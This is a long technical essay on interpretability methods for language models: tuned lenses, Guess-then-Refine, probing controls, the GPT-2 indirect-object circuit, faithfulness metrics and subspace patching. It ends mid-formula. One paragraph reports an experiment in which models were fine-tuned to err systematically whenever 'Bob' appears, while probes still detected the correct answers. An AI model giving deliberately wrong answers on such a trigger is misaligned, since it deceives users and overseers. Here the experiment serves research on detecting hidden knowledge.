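A residual network, or ResNet, classifies images with a stack of blocks that each add their output to a running state, much as transformer layers do. When Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a ResNet, most deletions did little harm, and the blocks also tolerated some reordering. Many researchers had assumed that every layer of a deep network builds a new and more abstract description of the image, which would mean that removing a layer leaves the next one with input it cannot use. This does happen in VGG, an older design that replaces the state at each layer. Deleting single layers from a VGG network that sorts images into ten classes raised its error to about 90%, the same as guessing.

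Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed an explanation. The first block in a group makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the blocks after it improve the estimate without changing what each feature stands for. If a(k) is the value of a feature after block k and A is the value it converges on, they require that

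average of (a(k) − A) over images = 0

for every block in the group. They ran a 50-layer ResNet on 5,000 images. The average error was close to zero in three of its four groups, and the spread of the errors shrank from one block to the next.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Subtracting the condition for one block from the condition for the next shows that each block's output only has to average zero, which can be true even of a block that adds an entirely new feature. The spread can also shrink without any block correcting another if A is simply the value at the end of the group. If three blocks add unrelated amounts, each with a standard deviation of 1, the remaining distance to A has a standard deviation of 1.41 after the first block, 1 after the second and 0 after the third.

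Greff and colleagues applied their account only within groups of layers. A ResNet changes the size of its state between groups, and they expected new kinds of feature to appear there. A transformer has no such boundaries, because its residual stream keeps the same size throughout. In their small language-modelling test, purely additive layers did barely better than ordinary ones, with a perplexity of 91.3 compared with 92.6. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Layers that could also shrink their old values reached 79.1. Greff and colleagues suggest that some language tasks require a network to replace features as well as adjust them.

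Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) trained four ResNets on small images for *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, the paper that gave refinement its usual definition. In two of the networks, the first few blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, and deleting those blocks ruined the network's performance. Later blocks changed the state little, and deleting most of them made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the early blocks build new representations and only the later ones refine them. In the other two networks, which had extra layers for resizing the state, most blocks appeared to refine.

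They also checked which image classifications the last five blocks of a 110-layer network corrected. Many were borderline cases, in which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. A late block can therefore raise accuracy while barely changing the probabilities.

### The gradient argument

Jastrzębski and colleagues also gave a reason to expect refinement in any network of this kind. Let loss(h) be the loss from applying the final classifier directly to the state h, and let F_j(h(j)) be what block j adds. Applying the earlier approximation for a small update at every block from i to the last gives

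loss(h(L)) ≈ loss(h(i)) + Σ_j F_j(h(j)) · ∂loss/∂h(j).

Training lowers the left side, so it favours blocks whose output has a negative dot product with the gradient.

The approximation holds only for small updates. Suppose the state is a single number, h = 1, and the loss is h², so the gradient is 2. For an update of −0.1, the formula predicts a change in loss of −0.2, and the true change is −0.19. For an update of −3, it predicts −6, but h becomes −2 and the loss rises by 3, even though the update opposes the gradient.

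Training also acts on the sum of the blocks' outputs, which leaves each block some freedom in what it writes. The previous-token head in the A B C A example wrote numbers that the output matrix does not use. The dot product of those numbers with this gradient would be zero, although the final prediction depended on them.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction by computing the cosine between each block's output and the gradient. The cosine is −1 if the output points directly opposite the gradient and 0 if the two are at right angles. The average cosine was negative for every block, and most negative for the later ones. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. In each of the model's 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time.

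The cosines were small, at most 0.05 in size. But random vectors with millions of entries are nearly at right angles, so even a small cosine can be far from what chance would produce. Belrose and colleagues compared 250 random vectors of the same length in pairs, and only 5% of the pairs had a cosine below −0.0006. Nearly all the model's cosines were below that value.

The result is solid, but it covers less than "95% of the time" suggests, because each cosine describes a whole chunk of text. The vectors had 8,388,608 entries, 4,096 for each of 2,048 token positions. If an update lowered the loss at 1,200 positions and raised it by similar amounts at the other 848, the chunk would still pass. And a cosine of 0.05 means that only 0.25% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest may carry information for later layers or other positions, and a circuit would work largely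 by passing on such information.

Random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat. A stricter baseline would pair each update with the gradient from an unrelated text. A layer that merely pushed every prediction towards common words would often align with that gradient too, so the comparison would show how much of the alignment is specific to the prompt.

Even a perfect score would not distinguish between the two accounts, because a specialised head that lowers the loss also passes the test. A layer could contain dozens of specialised heads that each help with one kind of text and do nothing elsewhere. Over 2,048 tokens, there would nearly always be some text that at least a few of them help with. The test supports the weak refinement account at the level of layers, but it does not show whether the layers are interchangeable.

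### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The gradient test gives the direction of an update but not the prediction at that point. The logit lens, which first appeared in a blog post in 2020, provides one by applying the model's last two steps early:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W_U · Norm(h(l)),

where W_U is the output matrix. This gives the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added nothing. On GPT-2, the readouts approach the final prediction fairly steadily with depth.

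On other models the method can fail badly. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the current input token. They also compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the model's own average. They measured the gap with the KL divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)),

which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits. Between a small and a large Pythia model, it was 0.0068 bits.

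Belrose and colleagues traced the failures to two problems. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out. The model may also represent the same information along different directions in different layers, whereas the output matrix fits only the last one. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

TunedLens_l(h(l)) = LogitLens(A_l · h(l) + b_l).

The vector b_l supplies the missing average, and the matrix A_l translates between directions. Each layer has its own pair. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and chooses A_l and b_l to minimise

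average over text of KL(final prediction ‖ TunedLens_l(h(l))).

The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, not the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. But training does reward it for reproducing the computation of later layers. Suppose layer 20 linearly converts a direction for "landmark in Rome" into the direction for the token "Rome". A lens at layer 10 can learn the same conversion, and "Rome" then appears in the readout ten layers before the model has computed it.

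The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the models that Belrose and colleagues tested, and its predictions improved smoothly with depth. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found the same kind of improvement in Mamba and RWKV, recurrent language models that pass information between positions without attention heads. Like transformers, these models add each layer's output to a running state. The smooth improvement may therefore come largely from this shared design, in which case it is weak evidence about the models' particular components.

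### Guess-then-Refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used tuned lenses to find out which tokens the early layers predict. They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points and recorded the top token at each layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They grouped the tokens by frequency. The ten most frequent tokens, which include "the", make up about a quarter of the text.

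At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens on more than 75% of prompts, compared with 33% at the final layer. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80% of the first-layer predictions that came from these ten, and almost all of those from outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern Guess-then-Refine. On their account, the early layers have gathered little context and so predict common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context.

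The top token can change without a large change in the prediction. If "the" falls from 0.21 to 0.19 while "Rome" rises from 0.19 to 0.21, the top token changes although each probability has moved by only 0.02. The 80% figure shows that early readouts are provisional, but it doesn't show whether the model revises them in small or large steps.

The layer at which the final token first became the top prediction also varied. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", but not until nearly layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For factual answers three tokens long, Pythia's first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

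All these measurements rely on the tuned lens, so Gupta and colleagues added a patching test that works without it. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered with a letter from A to D, and SST, a sentiment task answered with "positive" or "negative". Each prompt included four worked examples. They copied the state at the answer position from an SST run into the same layer of an MMLU run. After an early patch, the model still answered with a letter, presumably because the remaining layers could gather the options from the MMLU prompt. After a late patch, it answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

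In three of the models, the switch came close to the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top. It did not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral", which was not an option, stayed among the lens's top tokens for the sentiment task and made the transition appear too late.

The patching test is good evidence that the model settles on a set of possible answers somewhere in its middle layers. It does not show how, because a few heads that fetch the allowed labels would produce the same switch as many small adjustments. Gupta and colleagues also propose that the later layers reason between the options, but the patching test records only which set an answer belongs to, so their evidence for that claim still comes from the lens.

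### Where the frequent words come from

A tuned lens outputs a prediction even when the state contains almost no information about the prompt. It is trained to minimise the average KL divergence between its output and the model's final prediction, so if it cannot distinguish between a group of prompts, its best output for all of them is the average of their final predictions.

| Final prediction | "the" | "Rome" | "Paris" | "Berlin" |
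|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

A lens that cannot distinguish the three prompts will output the bottom row for all of them. Its top token will be "the", although the model's final prediction is never "the" and there may be nothing like a guess in the model at that layer. The frequent words in early readouts could come from the lens in this way.

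Gupta and colleagues gave three replies to the concern that the lens itself creates the pattern. One is that the average probability the lens gives each token in early layers matches the average at the final layer. This rules out a lens that inflates the probability of common words, but a lens that falls back on averages would also produce this match. In the table, such a lens gives "the" a probability of 0.30, the same as the model does.

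They also argue that a biased lens would favour common words at every layer, because the training is the same throughout, but only the early layers show this effect. However, a lens falls back on averages only where it can extract little else, so a biased lens would also favour common words only in the early layers.

Their retraining experiment is more informative. They trained a new lens for Pythia-6.9B in which "the" counted a thousandth as much in the loss. If the lens had predicted "the" only because it is a frequent word, it should then have largely stopped doing so, yet "the" remained the second most common top token in the early layers. This counts against the simplest version of the objection but may not settle the matter, because the lens cannot set each token's probability separately. It controls the probabilities of about 50,000 tokens through a vector of 4,096 numbers, so raising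 the other common words, which kept their full weight, may also raise "the". Reducing the weight of all ten tokens at once would be a stricter test.

If about 80% of the first-layer predictions from the top ten change, about 20% match the model's final choice. A lens that always gave the same token would be right only as often as the model finally chose that token, and all ten together account for just a third of the final choices. So the first layer probably carries some information about the prompt, though perhaps little more than the identity of the current token.

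The logit lens gives the opposite result, in which rare tokens dominate the early layers. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the method's known failures in those layers, but their description of early guesses then depends on one method. The evidence is better for the claim that early states support only a crude prediction than for the claim that the model has made one. The same doubt applies to the result for determiners, because a readout that favours common words will be right early whenever the final token is a common word. It applies less to the result for factual answers, because names are rarely among the most frequent tokens.

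### Smooth averages and sudden changes

Most of these curves pool many prompts, which can make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose that on every prompt a single head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step. The head's layer depends on the kind of prompt, and is equally likely to be any of layers 5 to 9.

| After layer | Prompts at 0.1 | Prompts at 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
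| 4 | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 80% | 20% | 0.26 |
| 6 | 60% | 40% | 0.42 |
| 7 | 40% | 60% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 20% | 80% | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

The average rises by 0.16 at each layer, as it would if every prompt improved gradually, but no individual prompt ever has a value of 0.42 or 0.58.

Ablation results can mislead in the same way. Each prompt needs only one of the five layers, so if nothing compensates for a missing head, deleting any one layer spoils a fifth of the prompts and lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.74. The equal drops make the layers look interchangeable, as if each contributed a little to every prompt.

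Predictions for real prompts do settle at different depths. Belrose and colleagues define a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. In Pythia 12B, prompts with a greater depth tended to be ones that the model learned later in training, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that different types of word also appear in the prediction at different layers. Averaging over this variation would hide any jumps in single prompts, though neither result shows that such jumps occur.

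In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) present a typical pooled curve as support for refinement. They gave GPT-2 XL the beginnings of 330 English idioms and used the logit lens to measure the loss on the missing last word after each of the 48 layers. The median loss fell at nearly every layer, even on idioms the model got wrong.

Using the median does not solve the problem. The median would jump at layer 7 in the table above, but it can fall gradually if prompts start from different losses. Suppose the starting losses are spread evenly between 4 and 12, and each layer brings a different random fifth of the prompts down to almost zero. The median goes from 8 to 7 to 5.3 before dropping to almost zero, even though each prompt changes in a single step.

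A better measure, calculated for each prompt before averaging, is the share of total improvement that comes from the largest single step. This share is 100% for every prompt in the table, and would be 20% if each prompt improved in five equal steps. Researchers need to calculate it in logits as well as probabilities because of the distortion described earlier.

Pooling prompts can make sharp jumps at different layers look like a gradual rise, but it cannot easily produce a sharp jump from gradual rises. If the average probability rises by 0.7 at one layer, most prompts must have risen sharply there. A sharp transition in a pooled curve, like the one Gupta and colleagues describe in their patching test, is therefore more informative about single prompts than a smooth one.

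### Readable information and used information

Curves for single prompts would still depend on what the lens can read, and a lens is a kind of probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, show how much a probe can contribute to its own success. They train a second probe of the same design on a control task with random labels, such as an arbitrary part of speech for each word, and define

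selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with low selectivity is flexible enough to learn almost anything, so its accuracy on the real task is little evidence about the model. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes of similar accuracy.

The control also has a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. If each word always has the same random label, any representation that identifies the word contains what the probe needs, which contradicts the assumption behind the measure that a representation cannot contain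 the answer to a random task.

A good control therefore has to rule out the particular shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a written chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so position gives the real probes no advantage over it. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing gives 0.5.

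Even a well-controlled probe can detect an answer that the model does not output. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B and a transformer of similar size to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The probes still picked out the correct answers, with an AUROC above 0.7, while the models gave wrong ones. The models may have used the correct answer to compute the wrong one, or computed the two separately. In either case, the probe's readout was not the model's current prediction.

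To test whether the model uses the same information as the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output. They replaced the hidden state's value along each direction with its average and ran the remaining layers. The effects on the lens's output and the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction with a large effect on the lens also had a noticeable effect on the model.

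An experiment on Pythia 160M replaced the contents of the ten most important directions at each layer with contents from other text. The resulting changes in the readout and the final output were more similar for later layers than for earlier ones. The lens is therefore least reliable as a guide to the final output in the early layers, where Guess-then-Refine depends on it most.

These interventions show that the model relies on the directions the lens reads, but not whether those directions affect the final logits directly, as a running estimate would, or serve as input to later heads that compute something new. Researchers have to trace where the information goes to distinguish the two possibilities.

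## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small through its attention heads, working back from the output to the prompt. To their knowledge it was the largest attempt of its kind, although GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and was orders of magnitude smaller than the best models of 2022. The circuit they found became the standard worked example. Other researchers have tested it so often that it is a good case for asking whether a circuit is a fact about the model or partly a product of the test.

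### The task and the measure

The model reads a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to supply the next word. The natural answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects and with the two names in either order. They scored the model by the indirect object's logit minus the subject's, which is positive when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". This difference isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves it unchanged. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had the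 higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy on the same task. A stricter rule, under which "Mary" must beat every token in the vocabulary, would produce a gap of this kind. The circuit describes how the model chooses between two names, but not how it comes to output a name at all.

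### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes what every later component receives from a head, so it cannot distinguish the head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. They paired each original sentence with another from the same template that uses three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, this second sentence has no right answer.

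The experimenter first chooses a head as the sender and, for example, the final residual stream or the query input of a later head as the receiver.

1. Run both sentences and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the partner sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Only the MLP layers and the normalisation steps recompute.
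3. Save the value that reaches the receiver in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.
5. Record how far the logit difference has fallen.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through a third head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so the measured effect is slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier.

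Suppose ordinary patching of a layer-7 head lowers the logit difference by 2. If path patching from that head to the final residual stream doesn't change the logit difference, and path patching from it to the queries of a layer-9 head lowers the difference by 2, then the layer-7 head affects the logit difference entirely by changing where the layer-9 head attends.

### How the heads pass information

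Wang and colleagues first looked for heads that affect the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the names in the prompt. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Position | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Word after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
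| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and pass on the same information |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Last word | Copy names when the name movers are missing |

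The three name movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending to a single name. The name was among the top five output logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the name's logit just as reliably. The researchers speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the loss when the model is wrong.

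The name movers depend on the four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 to distinguish the names. These heads could pass on the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues built sentences that kept one of these signals while changing the other, then patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The table gives the resulting logit difference.

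| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31p + 0.99t fits these values fairly well, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. Reversing the position therefore lowers the value by about 4.6 logits and reversing the name lowers it by about 2, so the information passed between the heads is mainly about location.

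The location comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads that have matched the two occurrences of "John" would normally raise the logit of "went", the word that followed the first one. Here they match the pattern as usual, but later heads use their output to find where the first "John" was, so their role depends on how later heads use their output. Wang and colleagues left some checks of these heads' weights undone and did not work out how the later heads find the location.

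This chain is good evidence of composition. The name movers depend on the output of the S-inhibition heads, which in turn depend on what earlier heads wrote at another position, so these layers could not do the same work in a different order. The chain also suggests that the lead for "Mary" appears late, since the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and the model's layers are numbered 0 to 11.

The evidence for localisation is weaker than the paper's 1.1% figure implies. That figure is the circuit's share of all head and token-position pairs, but the circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP layer in place. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model fail. The 26 heads are therefore enough only when the MLP layers are working too.

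Wang and colleagues also used their knowledge of the circuit to mislead the model. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second "Mary" should cause errors, so they added a short remark about her, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John hands something over. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra "John" had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. The result also counts against the simple rule. Under that rule, the model would discard both names and have to choose at random, but it still rated the right name as more likely over three-quarters of the time.

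### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. They isolated it by replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. Let F(M) be the full model's average logit difference and F(C) the circuit's.

A circuit is faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

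Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model remain alike when both lose the same heads. For a set K of heads from the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|,

where C∖K is the circuit without K. A large score means that the rest of the model contains something relevant that the circuit lacks. There are too many possible sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores, but a search that added heads one at a time to make the score as large as possible reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret most of them.

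Minimality requires that every head v matters in some setting. For each head, the researchers looked for a set K that made

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

large. Every head reached at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low bar, given that the researchers were free to choose K, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads shows that a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. It omits the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Removing heads at random and class by class showed that it was incomplete, although the step-by-step search found equally large failures in both circuits.

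### When either of two heads will do

Redundancy explains why these tests can give different results. Suppose two heads, A and B, each write 1 if they detect that "John" is the repeated name and 0 otherwise. A later head adds the two values and gives "Mary" a lead of 3.5 logits if the total reaches a threshold. Either head is enough to reach a threshold of 1, but a threshold of 2 requires both. In the table, ablating a head sets its output to 0, and the corrupted sentence has no repeated name.

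| Experiment | Lead if either suffices | Lead if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, nothing changed | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Original sentence, A ablated | 3.5 | 0 |
| Original sentence, A and B ablated | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted sentence, nothing changed | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted sentence, A patched in | 3.5 | 0 |
| Corrupted sentence, A and B patched in | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The two columns correspond to the OR and AND gates described earlier. Ablating one head at a time misses both heads in the OR gate, and patching one head at a time misses both in the AND gate.

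When either head suffices, the circuits containing A alone, B alone, and both heads are all perfectly faithful. Completeness rules out A alone. Removing K = {A} leaves that circuit empty, with a lead of 0, while the model still has B and a lead of 3.5. The circuit with both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because once K = {B} is removed, removing A as well lowers the lead by 3.5.

### How the score depends on the test

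In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tried several reasonable alternatives to Wang and colleagues' way of measuring faithfulness. The score fell when they replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with outputs from single three-name sentences instead of an average over many. It also fell when they ablated at every token position, including those where the circuit's heads are supposed to act.

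Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. When connections were ablated only at specific positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit's output favoured "Mary" more strongly than the full model's did. This result is awkward because this version of the test best fits the claim by Wang and colleagues, who specified their circuit in terms of connections and positions.

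The order of averaging matters too, as two invented sentences show.

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% or 138% |

Dividing the averages gives 89%, and averaging the two percentages gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second has no upper limit, because the full model may hardly prefer either name. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues found outliers of this size. Even without the outliers, the score varied widely between sentences. The circuit can therefore match the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

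Some of these choices only affect how researchers summarise the same results, but the choice of ablation changes what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training, so its algorithm is known. The transformer computes the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resampling replaces it with an identical value, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Three automated search methods found the circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues searched with the same kind of ablation they had used to define the correct circuit.

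The choice of ablation also affects what the circuit in GPT-2 small has to do. Mean ablation over sentences from the same template preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. Under zero ablation, it would have to supply that information too. A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation and the prompts. Once researchers have fixed these, the model determines whether the circuit passes the test.

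Shi and colleagues tested the circuit against three conditions for an ideal circuit, and it was one of two circuits that met none of them. The first condition is that the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half of the sentences. This is a severe test, since a circuit that scores 0.01 lower than the model on every sentence fails it as clearly as one that scores 3 lower. The second is that the score of the model without the circuit should be statistically independent of the full model's score. It was not, so the remaining components still hold some relevant information. The third is that every connection should be necessary, but the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections with little effect on faithfulness.

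This last test removes one connection at a time from the circuit and measures the effect. In the example where either head suffices, both heads would count as unnecessary under this test but necessary under the minimality test of Wang and colleagues. Some of the removable 20% may be redundant in this way. In a more lenient comparison, the circuit was more faithful than random circuits, even when these contained 90% of the model's connections.

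Average scores can also mislead if different sentences rely on different heads. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness on sentences where the subject's name comes first, which hints at such a difference. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises standard search methods for averaging importance scores over all prompts and returning one circuit, without checking whether the model processes the prompts in the same way.

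*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a newer method that extracts a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that appear in at least a chosen share of the circuits. It applies this method to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and measures the effects of ablation on 200 other prompts. If half of the prompts relied on head A and half on head B, a search that averages over prompts could present both heads as parts of one mechanism. A 90% threshold would exclude both heads, showing that no single circuit serves all the prompts.

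### Many circuits in one network

Even when the test is fixed, more than one circuit may pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

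They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The circuits allowed about 45,500 consistent readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction: they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when patched. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two algorithms on the network and found perfect matches for both, in 159 different arrangements.

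As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, but going beyond four gates did not reduce it significantly further. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These networks are far simpler than a language model. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many circuits can easily agree on all of them, whereas varied text gives two circuits far more chances to disagree. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that recognises handwritten digits, but those layers were also only three neurons wide, and the network had to distinguish only two digits. They reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

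More recent work suggests that it persists. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of groups of neurons like those reported as circuits in pre-trained language models, using natural-language questions. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling also gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

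A review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes several circuits in Llama-2 7B that write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that, under certain assumptions about the model, one task can have circuits with no parts in common. This means that one circuit's success at a task is not evidence against another circuit, though the proof does not show how often such circuits occur in practice.

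### The subspace-patching illusion

Patching can also mislead researchers who look for information inside a component. Instead of replacing a component's whole activation h with its value h′ from another prompt, they replace only its value along one direction v of length 1:

h_patched = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can change the output as intended even when the model does not normally use that direction. Their example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

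h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 ignores the third unit. Patching along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output of the x = 5 run, so the patch appears to have moved the signal perfectly, but the third unit, which carries the signal, still holds 1. The patch used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

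Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the indirect-object task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, using an automated search that favours any direction that changes the answer when patched. One search covered the MLP in layer 8, and another covered the residual stream just after it. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. A 100% reduction in the logit difference means that, on average, the two names have equal logits, and a larger reduction means that the wrong name has the higher logit.

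| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | After removing the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | not applicable |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, which does nothing by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, as it should if the model uses it. Patching the whole MLP layer, which includes the MLP direction, slightly helped the model give the right answer. An MLP layer in this model has many disconnected directions because it reduces 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions don't affect the output.

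Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply is that an explanation found by this search remains useful because it still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. This is a fair defence if the goal is control, but it does not address the objection that the explanation puts the information in the wrong place.

There is also a question of whether the misleading direction is any less real than the other. In the toy network, patching along v changes the output by

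(w_in · v)(w_out · v)(x′ − x),

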